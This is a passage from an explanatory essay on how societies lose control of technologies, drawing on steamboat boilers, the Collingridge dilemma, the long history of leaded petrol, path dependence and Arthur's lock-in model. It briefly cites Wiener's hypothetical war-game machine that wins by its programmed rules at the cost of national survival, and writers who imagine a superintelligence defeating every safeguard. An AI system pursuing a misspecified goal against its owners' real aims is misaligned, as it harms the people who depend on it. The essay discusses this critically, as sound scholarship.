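# Why transformative technologies are hard to keep under control: mechanisms and historical evidence

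## What it means to control a technology

People have complained for at least two centuries that technology is out of control. The complaint covers problems as different as a boiler bursting, rivals copying an inventor's work, and a country becoming unable to manage without cars. Engineers, historians and philosophers have each studied some of these problems, often using the word "control" in different senses.

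On 25 April 1838, the steamboat *Moselle* left Cincinnati and stopped about a mile up the Ohio River to take on passengers. The captain, Isaac Perrin, kept the boilers at full steam during the stop so he could speed past the city and overtake another boat, according to Ohio Memory's *The Steamboat Moselle Disaster*. As the boat pulled away, all four boilers exploded, killing at least 85 people, including Perrin.

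### Operators, makers and societies

Operator control is the ability of the people running a machine to stop or correct it in time. On a steamboat, it depended largely on a safety valve, which let steam out of the boiler, and on who had the authority to open it, which was not always clear. After a boiler exploded on the Hudson River steamboat *Reindeer*, the captain was tried in the New York circuit court in *United States v. Farnham* (1853). Witnesses said that engineers commonly ran the engine independently of the captain. The judge told the jury that this practice had no basis in law, and that the captain commanded the steam as he commanded everything else on board.

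Maker control is the ability of inventors and developers to decide how their technology is used, copied and changed. Robert Fulton, who launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, had much of this control because the New York legislature gave him and his backer a monopoly on steam navigation in the state's waters. The Supreme Court broke the monopoly in 1824. Steamboat building then surged, as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts, and nobody connected with Fulton had control over the new owners.

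Social control is a society's ability to redirect, limit or abandon a technology without unbearable losses. Congress was able to pass a weak law on steamboat boilers in 1838, but giving up steamboats would have been much harder, because by then the river towns lived off the trade the boats carried. This definition depends heavily on which losses count as bearable, and people will disagree about that.

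People can keep one of these kinds of control and lose another. A careful driver can stop a car at any red light, even in a country that could not give up cars without rebuilding its cities. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann points out that people debate whether to accept, regulate or ban emerging technologies while they take cars, power plants and antibiotics as given. On the *Moselle*, by contrast, the crew lost control of the boat, but Congress could still act. When makers lose control of a technology, someone else often gains it. Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms industry, wrote that "men may be captives, but only of other men," and thought that talk of people in the grip of their weapons hid this.

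This matters most for a transformative technology, which spreads through many activities and changes how people do them. Shoe shops in the 1950s used X-ray machines to fit shoes. The machines carried a hidden risk, but they served one small purpose, and a shop could go back to measuring feet by hand. Steam power, by contrast, drove mines, mills, ships and railways, and no single trade could decide to do without it.

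"Technology" here also means more than hardware. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) uses the word to cover apparatus (the devices), technique (skills and routines), organization, and the networks that connect people and apparatus across great distances. An inspector who passed the steamboat *Moselle*'s boilers, for example, would have checked only the apparatus, and not the crew's technique of holding steam at a landing.

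### Why speed and efficiency matter

The faster a technology acts, the less time its operator has to react. This problem was central to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warnings about automation. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes are good. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) adds that having the means to act is not enough. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because he cannot feel the position of his body. Similarly, people may be able to switch a machine off but not know that they should until it is too late.

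Efficiency can do similar damage by removing slack. The German mobilisation plan of 1914 moved two million men on a timetable that specified how many train axles would cross a given bridge in a given time. Winner, following the historian Barbara Tuchman, recounts that Kaiser Wilhelm II had second thoughts on 1 August and ordered the advance in the west to stop. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that it could not be done. Tuchman cites evidence that it could, but the Kaiser had only Moltke's word to rely on.

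Makers struggle to control a technology because its speed and efficiency attract adopters who have their own plans for it. Competitors may then feel they have no choice but to adopt it too. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, quoted by Winner, believed that the success of the scientific nations forced science and engineering on countries whose traditions did not incline them toward either. Wiener felt the same helplessness about his own field. "We do not even have the choice of suppressing these new technical developments," he wrote, in a passage that Radical Notes reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*.

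Societies come to depend on technologies that work well. Older methods lose their customers, then their equipment and skilled workers, and going back gets more expensive each year. Entrenchment is this growth of dependence to the point where change is slow and expensive.

Better safety equipment can fail to reduce danger because people sometimes use the added safety to go faster. In *Why Things Bite Back*, an interview in Invention & Technology, the historian Edward Tenner said that early buyers of cars with antilock brakes tended to be risk-takers, who used the brakes to drive faster and in worse conditions. He described this as the observation that started him thinking, but it does not establish that antilock brakes made driving more dangerous overall.

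### Accidents on the way, and the choice of destination

Discussions of dangerous technology tend to confuse how to avoid accidents on the way to a goal with whether the goal was well chosen. A stronger boiler would have helped protect the *Moselle*'s passengers, but it would not have affected whether they gained anything from a race past Cincinnati.

Wiener's example of a bottle factory shows that a machine can work as programmed and still ruin its owner. The owner programs the factory for maximum productivity, learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier, and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell. Wiener also described a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch a real attack. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules at the cost of national survival. He concluded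 that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Preventing accidents can create a different kind of harm. Chemists designed fluorocarbons to keep refrigerators from exploding, which Tenner describes as a serious problem in the 1920s. The chemicals worked, but their use later damaged the ozone layer. It would be harsh to blame the chemists for choosing badly, since they could not have foreseen the damage. David Collingridge later named this predicament the dilemma of control, in which a technology's harms become known only when it is no longer easy to change.

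The accident question gets far more attention, and Winner's experience suggests that this is partly because there is a profession that works on it.

Engineers and inspectors can work on boilers. Winner reports that when he questioned a project's purpose, engineers typically answered that their job was to solve the problem they were given, and that an outsider had no business questioning the solution. He may be caricaturing them a little. Francis Bacon, the early advocate of experimental science, had warned in 1620 that nobody can run a course properly "when the goal itself has not been rightly placed". He then immediately defined the goal as giving human life new discoveries and powers.

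In destination-focused development, people organise the work around a goal they settled on before it started, such as a speed, an output or a date, and treat safety as a constraint or a delay. Perrin's stop was a very small example, because he was set on passing the other boat and letting off steam would have delayed him. The goal may still be excellent. A vaccine programme with a deadline can fit this definition.

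### Stories of runaway inventions

These worries are much older than steam power. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (Ashliman, 2008) collects versions of a tale that Lucian, a satirist who wrote in Greek, told in the second century. A young man overhears a magician's three-syllable spell and uses it to make a pestle carry water. He doesn't know how to stop it, and when he splits it with an axe, both halves carry water. Goethe's ballad of 1797 follows the same plot with a broom. In both versions the master comes home and ends the flood with a few words, so the magic could be controlled by someone who knew how. In a Scottish variant, a tailor's apprentice turns a pin in a farmhouse wall to get milk and cannot stop the flow. He drains every cow in the valley, and the neighbours bear the loss.

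In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the problem lies with the maker rather than the operator. Victor Frankenstein runs away from his creature on the night it comes to life and leaves it to fend for itself. Winner considers the novel the closest thing to a definitive modern parable about technological creation, and he complains that Hollywood lost the point. In the familiar film version, the disaster follows from a faulty part, a criminal's brain that an assistant stole by mistake.

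In an essay for Palladium Magazine, Evan Zimmerman (2026) compares fears about AI with these older stories and prefers the Golem, the clay figure of Jewish legend, to Frankenstein's monster. He argues that the Golem at least protected the Jews of Prague and its makers could stop it, whereas Frankenstein's monster does nothing good. That description fits the films better than the book, in which the creature gathers firewood for a poor family and saves a girl from drowning.

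Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, describes a whole society losing control of its machines. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than animals had. In the letter, people tend, feed and improve the machines and end up in the position of well-kept horses and dogs, without the machines ever rebelling. Butler proposed destroying every machine at once. He added that any objection that this was impossible would prove "that our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

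The letter is at least partly a joke, and Butler later worked the idea into his novel *Erewhon* (1872). But his test is close to the definition of social control. It is too broad, though, because people could not give up farming either, and few of them feel enslaved to the plough. Judging whether a dependence is objectionable also requires asking whether people would choose it again and what they could still change about it.

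Scholars took up the theme in earnest between the 1950s and the 1980s, among them Wiener, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, Winner, Collingridge and Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex systems. Winner asked which ordinary beliefs had to be failing for so many sensible people to say something so odd. He found three: that people know best what they have made, that they have it firmly under control, and that technology is a neutral tool whose effects depend on its use. Wiener had already described a counterexample to the first two, checkers programs that could beat the person who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

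### Engineering, social and Winnerian control

These writers did not share one idea of control. In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, Elkus distinguishes three and admits to not being neutral among them. The three ideas are about what it means to have control, so they apply whether the controller is an operator, a maker or a society.

In the engineering sense, which comes from Wiener, control means getting a machine to do what its designer intended. Wiener approached this through a theological puzzle: how could God lose a game to a creature he had made? A machine can learn to beat its designer at a game if it can identify all the legal moves, score them by a clear criterion, and adjust its play to score higher. The proposed remedy is more engineering, with better specifications and better ways to predict failures and limit the damage. Elkus thinks that some later writers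 on superintelligent machines have trapped themselves by imagining an opponent that can defeat any safeguard and then calling for research on safeguards. They could answer that the research is meant to prevent such an opponent from arising.

The social sense of control concerns whose intentions count. In this sense, a technology is under control when it meets the needs of the people it affects, and the remedy when it doesn't is to give them a say in its design. Elkus retells a story about Jessica, a teenager who can't afford security software and whose old laptop ends up secretly recording her. The computer security field developed to protect armies and large organisations from foreign intelligence services, and its products suit customers with staff and budgets.

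A technology's origins are a weak guide to its effects. Robert Caro's biography of the New York planner Robert Moses alleged that Moses had ordered low overpasses on Long Island to keep buses, and so poorer people, away from the beaches. Elkus says that later work discredited the claim, and uses Winner's argument that knowing who designed a thing does not reveal its consequences. Winner himself had helped make the overpass story famous in a 1980 essay.

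In Winner's sense, people can lose control of technology even when machines follow their instructions and no one intends harm. People adopt a technology for their own purposes, then gradually change those purposes to fit it. Winner calls this reverse adaptation in a passage excerpted by Mars Hill Audio. For example, software users work around a bug for so long that they forget it is a bug. Armies adopt information technology so that lower ranks can make more decisions, but generals then use the video links to command corporals.

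The idea that people's aims shift to suit a machine is the bleakest of the three and the hardest to test, because people whose aims have shifted will say they are satisfied, just as people whom the machine serves well will. An observer needs other evidence, such as the aims that adopters wrote down at the start, or what they would now lose by stopping.

Historians, engineers and philosophers have proposed several mechanisms by which people lose control of a technology. Its harms become clear only after people have come to depend on it, when it is hard to change. Some machines act faster than anyone can correct them. People reduce safety margins to meet schedules and output targets, and complex systems fail in ways that nobody foresaw. Rivals go ahead with technologies that a cautious maker would hold back. People may also come to want whatever their machines can supply.

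## Why harms are discovered late

David Collingridge set out the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that controlling a technology is difficult, "and not rarely impossible". Early on, when people could still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to warrant doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Sollie argues in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* that this is not a dilemma. He may be right about the word, since a dilemma is usually a choice between two bad options and Collingridge describes two obstacles that arise one after the other.

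Controlling a technology late is expensive and slow because the technology is already entrenched. Research does little about that, since a country may know exactly what its power stations do to the air and still need the electricity. Early ignorance seems more excusable if nobody could have known about the harm, so it matters how often people really did not know.

### Harms that early tests miss

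Some harms appear only at scale. A few thousand cars burning leaded petrol would have left little trace, but by 1973 American cars were emitting about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year, which settled in dust and soil. Other harms take time to appear. Lead builds up in the body and can cause illness years after exposure, so a trial lasting a few months will tend to miss the harm. Harms can also come from uses that nobody planned. Sollie's examples of such uses are ARPANET, a network for academic and military data that grew into the internet, and the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell apparently could not imagine people using for private calls.

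Widespread use can also hide a harm. Researchers learn what a substance does by comparing exposed people with unexposed people, and they can't do this once everyone has been exposed.

New technologies do not always bring new kinds of harm, though. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that even a disruptive invention "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Engineers can often predict what a new machine will burn, what waste it will leave and where the waste will go. The article counts most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over forty years as cases of such familiar harms. On that reasoning, the harm from leaded petrol should have been easy to foresee. The additive was new, but Dioscorides, a physician in Nero's army, had already observed that lead "makes the mind give way".

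### Leaded petrol and the warnings of the 1920s

In December 1921, General Motors researchers in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock, a premature ignition of the fuel that limited engine compression and power. The dose cost about a penny. Thomas Midgley, who led the work, calculated that the additive could bring in about $36 million a year, according to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005). Sales began in February 1923.

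Several scientists had objected before then. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang near the ground on busy streets. The Surgeon General wrote to ask General Motors whether it had considered public health. Midgley replied that the company had given the question "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. Needleman and Gee describe this exchange in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's series "Late lessons from early warnings". Herbert Needleman was a leading opponent of leaded petrol, and his opposition shows in the chapter, but Kovarik's account agrees on the main points.

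General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. The Bureau had to submit drafts for approval to the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive, and Bureau staff had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in internal letters. The Bureau found little danger to the public. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the country's leading authority on lead, pointed out that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate, so the experiment had not tested the danger Clark was worried about.

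In October 1924, workers making a lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five died within a week. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. The Surgeon General held a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925, after which Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of experts studied whether leaded petrol was safe.

The 1925 conference on leaded gasoline lasted less than seven hours. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist speaking for the industry, said there was no evidence of risk to the public. David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, thought the hazard was clear and said that only long and careful study could show it was safe to continue. Alice Hamilton accepted that a company might control conditions inside a factory, but asked how anyone could "control the whole country". Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called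 the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, made the best forecast. He told a meeting of safety engineers that lead poisoning would come on so insidiously that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* dates the speech to April 1925, a month before the conference.

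The expert committee had seven months and studied 252 people, mostly garage workers, drivers and factory hands. One member used an Ethyl laboratory test to estimate the public's exposure. In that test, 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik thinks that much lead would stay only in a new engine, and independent measurements in the 1960s found far more lead in the air. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that widespread use might create conditions very different from those it had studied, and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease. It urged the Public Health Service to get money from Congress for long-term studies. The committee had more or less described the dilemma of control 54 years before Collingridge did, and its proposed remedy was sensible, but the Public Health Service never carried out the studies.

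### Robert Kehoe's hold on the evidence

For the next forty years the industry paid for nearly all the research on leaded petrol, and Kehoe directed much of it. He was a professor at the University of Cincinnati, medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, and head of a laboratory that Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors had paid to set up. He held that people absorb lead naturally, that their bodies can cope with it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold.

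Critics spotted a flaw in Kehoe's evidence early. He had compared workers who handled the additive with men who had other jobs in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body could not be very harmful. Edsall and Henderson objected that the second group was probably breathing the fumes too. Kehoe eventually saw their point and went to a farming village outside Mexico City, far from any industry. He found lead in the villagers' food, utensils and excreta, and took this as confirmation that lead in the body was natural, although he had shown only that it was common.

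*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes Kehoe's rule as a strict separation of hard facts about harm from conjecture. In practice, the rule let the industry regulate itself until somebody produced evidence of harm. It works badly when the people demanding data also fund almost all the research. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl petrol, on the ground that it was entirely safe.

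The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He was measuring lead in meteorites to date the Earth, and found that lead from his surroundings, including his own hair, kept contaminating his samples. After learning to keep it out, he could see how much lead modern life had added. In a 1965 paper, he argued that Kehoe's "normal" levels were typical but not natural. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead* reports that he put the average American's lead at a hundred times the natural amount, while Needleman and Gee give about 600 times for his work as a whole. By either estimate, the Mexican villagers had not been an uncontaminated comparison group. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" and recommended publication so that others could demolish it.

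Patterson had shown that people carried unnatural amounts of lead, but not that it harmed them. Needleman produced some of the most important evidence of harm in 1979, by measuring lead in children's milk teeth. Children with more lead had lower IQ scores, by an average of about four points according to Sutton in Chemistry World and five according to Needleman and Gee. A correlation like this can mislead, because children who breathe more exhaust may be worse off in other ways. But a later analysis pooled seven groups of children and found a loss of about six IQ points as blood lead rose from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre. In the 1960s, US health officials had considered a child's blood lead elevated only at 60.

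By 1979 the United States was already cutting lead in petrol, partly for a reason unrelated to health. Lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, and General Motors had announced in 1970 that it would fit converters to comply with the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a phased reduction on health grounds in 1973, and won on appeal in 1976. The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991. Many other countries took much longer. The UN Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) counts 117 countries that still used leaded petrol in 2002. Sales for cars ended worldwide in July 2021, when Algeria's service stations stopped supplying it.

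### Was the knowledge missing or overruled?

Some of the knowledge needed to recognise lead's harms was missing in 1925. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* reports that researchers could not generally measure small quantities of lead until the late 1960s and early 1970s. Henderson, who warned of the danger, thought that 999 in 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise lead poisoning in a patient who had inhaled lead. Low-level lead poisoning has no obvious symptoms, and Bellinger and Bellinger add that the idea of such a disease was new. Those who gave warnings were also not always right. Henderson told newspapers that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could release enough gas to cause mania among passers-by. An official in 1925 would have struggled to tell which of his predictions to believe.

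People with a stake in tetraethyl lead also denied what was already known about alternatives. In October 1921 Midgley drove a car to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on petrol blended with 30 per cent alcohol, and praised alcohol as a clean fuel that did not knock. In April 1925 he told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material available to prevent knock. Alcohol might have lost a fair comparison, since Midgley had put the cost of making it from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, although Ford told a member of the expert committee that it cost 10 to 20 cents. Benzene, another alternative, later turned out to cause cancer. The Surgeon General had planned for the May conference to spend two or three days on alternatives, but it ended without doing so and never made the comparison.

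A good deal more could have been learned, but nobody did the studies that the committee had said in 1926 were needed. Although 1920s instruments might have missed the effect on children's intelligence, independent researchers could at least have measured the air in the streets and looked for a better comparison group.

Collingridge says that early knowledge is not enough to *warrant* control, but how much is enough depends on a decision about who has to prove what. Looking at the same evidence, Edsall thought the companies should show that a known poison was safe before selling it to everyone, while Howard thought the doctors should show that it was dangerous. More toxicology would probably not have changed the mind of Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl. He told the conference that leaded petrol was safe. A week earlier he had written privately that he agreed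 with a colleague who wanted to stop its use, but that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".

Leaded petrol therefore fits the dilemma only partly. In 1925 people knew enough to justify a delay and a serious study, though not enough to prove the damage that later appeared. The other half of the dilemma also fits imperfectly, because control was certainly slow but may not have been very costly. Germany cut the permitted lead in petrol in 1972 and again in 1976, and the cost to its economy seems to have been insignificant, despite predictions of a substantial one.

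### The "Late lessons" cases

The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of these histories, many of which resemble that of leaded petrol. British factory inspectors reported harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain did not ban the last common form until 1999. Some of the delay arose because asbestos diseases can take decades to develop, but manufacturers also influenced what people heard. Needleman and Gee recount that early studies of asbestos workers replaced "cancer" with less familiar terms such as "malignancy" at the manufacturers' request. At Minamata in Japan, a doctor at the Chisso company discovered that its waste was causing mercury poisoning, and the company had him suppress the finding.

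Midgley also invented the fluorocarbons that made refrigerators safer. They are a better example of missing knowledge, because at first there was no warning to overrule. Reassurances with little evidence behind them came only after there were warnings. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists newly identified causes of harm among the problems that societies handle worst. The comparison between Midgley's two inventions partly supports this, but the response to lead took half a century even though the cause was familiar.

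The "Late lessons" histories cannot show how often early warnings are right, because the editors mostly chose cases in which the harm was real and the response was late, rather than false alarms or dangers that officials dealt with promptly. Needleman and Gee's chapter mentions the European Environment Agency's warnings in 2007, 2009 and 2011 about mobile phones and head cancer, which have so far held up much less well than Henderson's warning about leaded petrol. The histories do show that late discovery can involve more than ignorance, but not how common this is.

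*Social Control of Technological Risks* covers a wider range of outcomes and is more optimistic. It credits the United States and other industrial democracies with remarkable success in limiting pollution and other technological risks. It argues that people who want controls often lose "in the first round or two", but that the case for regulating a product gets easier to win as the product spreads. For leaded petrol, this early stage lasted about forty years. The article also concedes that late controls count as success only if nature can tolerate the delay.

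### Choosing technologies that people can correct

Most writers who cite Collingridge discuss only the dilemma, although much of his work was about ways around it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) found that the literature on responsible innovation, a movement to build public concerns into research, often cites him but engages little with his arguments.

Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, so he wanted decision-makers to ask what would happen if they were wrong rather than rely on better forecasting. Corrigibility, in his sense, is the ease with which people can find and correct a mistaken decision about a technology. Control cost is the cost of applying the remedy, and response time is how long it takes to discover the mistake and correct it. A choice has low sensitivity to error if the response time is short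 and being wrong costs little more than being right. When nobody could estimate the control cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because there would be less to write off. He also wanted societies to keep several technologies available so that they could switch between them.

Suppose a power company expects to need another 1,000 megawatts in ten years. It can start one large station now, or order 100-megawatt units that take two years each to build. If demand stalls in the fourth year, the company can stop ordering small units, but if it chose the large station, it is left with a half-built plant. The large station may well produce cheaper electricity if the forecast is right, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility can mean giving up economies of scale. His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence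 on specialised infrastructure. He studied them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

Leaded petrol does surprisingly well on Collingridge's criteria. Drivers needed no special infrastructure for it, and refiners could reduce the lead content in stages. Discovering the mistake and getting officials to accept it took a long time. Collingridge knew the case, having supervised McEvoy's (1979) thesis on lead in petrol. The case exposes a gap in his criteria, or at least in a quick reading of them. Governments could reverse the decision to allow leaded petrol, but its effects on children's brains are mostly permanent.

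Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, object that people who took Collingridge's criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies. This seems too strong if the criteria are used to rank options, since the small power units in the example are also a technology. The objection is stronger for inventions that only work at a large scale. Genus and Stirling raise a similar problem with climate change, which seems to require fast, sweeping changes, while Collingridge recommends small steps. They suggest that small steps can add up to radical change, but admit that the tension remains.

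### The hedging circle

Collingridge also described how a forecast can help bring about the future it predicts. He called this the hedging circle, and his main example was energy planning. Planners fear blackouts more than spare capacity, so they assume generous growth in demand. They have few supply technologies to choose from, mainly large central power stations, so they build more of those. Consumers adjust to the extra supply by using more energy. This makes the forecast look sound, and the planners assume generous growth again.

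If planners count only a failure to meet forecast demand as a mistake, expanding the existing system will always look safer to them than investing in efficiency or in smaller, scattered sources. They never test whether people could manage comfortably with less than the forecast. Besides affecting costs, following one path therefore leaves a society knowing little about the others.

British energy use gives some reason to doubt the generous forecasts. An analysis in New Energy World compared more than 80 UK energy scenarios from 2002 to 2009 with what happened later, and found that demand fell to a level presented as plausible in only one of them. The fall also suggests that the circle can be escaped. According to the analysis, it came from significant efficiency improvements in homes, industry and services, one of the options that the circle makes look risky.

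### Who is doing the controlling?

Ron Johnston (1984) and Asle Kiran (2012) criticised Collingridge for separating technology from society, as though society responds to a device only once it is finished. People's habits, laws and expectations shape a technology while engineers are still designing it. Kiran's objection was partly practical. If technical and social choices develop together, simply dividing the process into early and late misses much of the period in between, when users and designers are still working out what the technology is for. Liebert and Schmidt add that Collingridge was never very specific about what "early" and "late" meant.

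In 1985, Collingridge replied to Johnston that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling call this reply somewhat defensive. It is partly fair, because the hedging circle makes no sense without planners and consumers. But the dilemma itself invites the reading Johnston objected to, because it describes a technology moving through stages without specifying who is trying to control it.

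A more serious problem is who that somebody is. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence when others have far more power. He did write about unequal funding for experts, official secrecy, and the domination of a field by a few authorities, which Genus and Stirling discuss as the "Kehoe problem". He also thought that learning by trial and error required different interest groups to share power, "each having a veto", but he had no way to get from existing institutions to that arrangement.

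Genus and Stirling still think Collingridge's work is worth recovering, mainly for the qualities it recommends in technologies and in decisions about them, such as openness, flexibility and reversibility. They conclude that democracy is the most responsible way to govern innovation. The history of leaded petrol suggests that the details of how this democracy worked would matter a great deal. Bellinger and Bellinger note that the families whose children suffered most were often poor and had little political influence. Those families might not have received a veto in 1925. If every group had held a veto in 1973, the Ethyl Corporation could have used its veto to keep lead in petrol.

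## How a technology becomes hard to change

Refiners could take lead out of petrol gradually, but a railway cannot change its gauge, the distance between the rails, in the same way, because a train needs the same gauge all along its route. More than half of the world's railway routes have a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces this gauge to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. The railway pioneer George Stephenson had worked with those carts and kept the gauge he knew. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, but Stephenson's is still used, even for trains that run at 300 kilometres an hour.

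### How dependence builds up

An owner who has already paid for a machine compares the cost of running it with the full cost of a replacement. Suppose the old machine costs 60 a year to run, while a new one costs 40 a year to run and 30 a year to pay off. It makes sense to keep the old machine, even if nobody would buy one like it today. Sunk costs stop mattering when the machine wears out, and Puffert considers them the least interesting reason why old technology persists. They cannot explain the gauge, since none of the original equipment is still in use.

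A technology becomes hard to change when its parts must fit together but wear out at different times. When a railway replaces its track, the new track has to fit the wheels it already owns, and new wheels have to fit the existing track. The railway never needs to replace everything at once, which is when switching to a different gauge would be cheap.

A shared standard also ties each railway to its neighbours. A company that changed its gauge alone could no longer run trains onto the next company's line. For the same reason, new railways nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers wanted a different one. Every railway that adopted the standard made it more useful to the next one, and added another party that would have to agree to any later change.

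Skills and habits also make a technology hard to change, though they are harder to see on a balance sheet. Skilled workers who change to a new method are slow at first, and they usually teach beginners the method they already know. Habits can also shape how places are built. American cities that grew up after the car are laid out differently from the older cities of the East Coast, and a family that lives ten miles from the nearest shop has little choice but to depend on a car.

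According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought that people who make a living from a technology could avoid criticism most easily where outside scrutiny was weak, as it was for leaded petrol. He also saw a danger in competition, which people usually expect to produce variety. If rival firms or countries all imagine the same future, they compete to reach it first and nobody explores the alternatives.

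### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

Dependence on a technology can start from very little. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a contest between two new technologies, A and B. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a single, permanent choice. Half prefer A and half prefer B. An adopter's payoff is the value they personally place on the technology plus a bonus, r, for every earlier adopter of the same technology. The bonus could come from makers improving the technology as they gain experience, or from adopters having more people to share files, parts or railway track with.

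Take an adopter who prefers A. Call the personal value of the two technologies a and b, and the numbers of earlier adopters nA and nB. This adopter gives up A when b + r·nB is greater than a + r·nA. Rearranged, the condition is:

nB − nA > (a − b) / r

So the adopter abandons the preferred technology once its rival leads by more than the preference gap divided by r. In Puffert's example, A is worth 10 to this adopter, B is worth 8, and r is 0.1, so the adopter chooses B once its lead exceeds 2/0.1, or 20.

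| Earlier adopters of A | Earlier adopters of B | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 50 | 60 | 15 | 14 |
| 50 | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| 50 | 80 | 15 | 16 |

While the lead is below 20, each adopter chooses the technology they prefer, so the lead rises or falls by one with each new adopter, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Sooner or later, chance puts one technology more than 20 ahead. After that, even adopters who prefer the other technology choose the leader, so the lead can only grow.

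On average, it takes 400 adopters (20 squared) for either technology to gain a lead of 20. The split might then be 210 to 190, which most observers would call an evenly divided market, although the outcome is practically settled. If r were 0.2 instead, a lead of 10 would be enough, and it would take about 100 adopters on average. The more people gain from using what others use, the sooner the outcome is settled. This makes the dilemma of control worse, because people have had less time to learn about either technology.

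Preferences still affect the outcome. Suppose A's supporters have a gap of 2 and B's supporters a gap of 1. B's supporters will choose A once it leads by more than 10, while A's supporters will choose B only once it leads by more than 20. A then wins about two times in three.

An earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), defined small events as those outside the observer's knowledge. The early events in Arthur's account still have causes. For example, someone's old machine breaks down in March rather than May, and that changes the order in which people choose.

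Arthur needed a second version of his model to show that the winning technology can be worse than the loser. In this version, everyone has the same preferences, but the technologies improve at different rates. A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 with every ten. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone else. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number.

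The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that a company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and recover the losses later. Puffert replied that the company would have to know how good B would become, which people often don't know about new technologies. Both points seem right, so an inferior technology is hardest to displace when nobody owns its rival, or when the owner has little money or a poor forecast of how good the rival will become.

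The model does not apply to every technology. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites, so it tends to share the market with other sources. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, coexisted into the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton. The model explains why newcomers follow the leader, but it leaves out what existing users would lose by switching because it assumes they never switch.

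Arthur made a more important concession in 1983, that the most common real case fits none of his models. People adopt a technology because it suits their circumstances, and then the circumstances change. A technology can therefore become entrenched without any bad luck at the start. British railways had small goods wagons that were good enough when they were built, but by 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen was mocking these "silly little bobtail carriages", which looked absurd next to what modern traffic required.

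### The QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) examines why the QWERTY keyboard won despite early alternatives. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arranged its letters in the early 1870s partly to stop his typewriter's metal typebars from jamming. Other designs soon did away with typebars, and some machines came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States.

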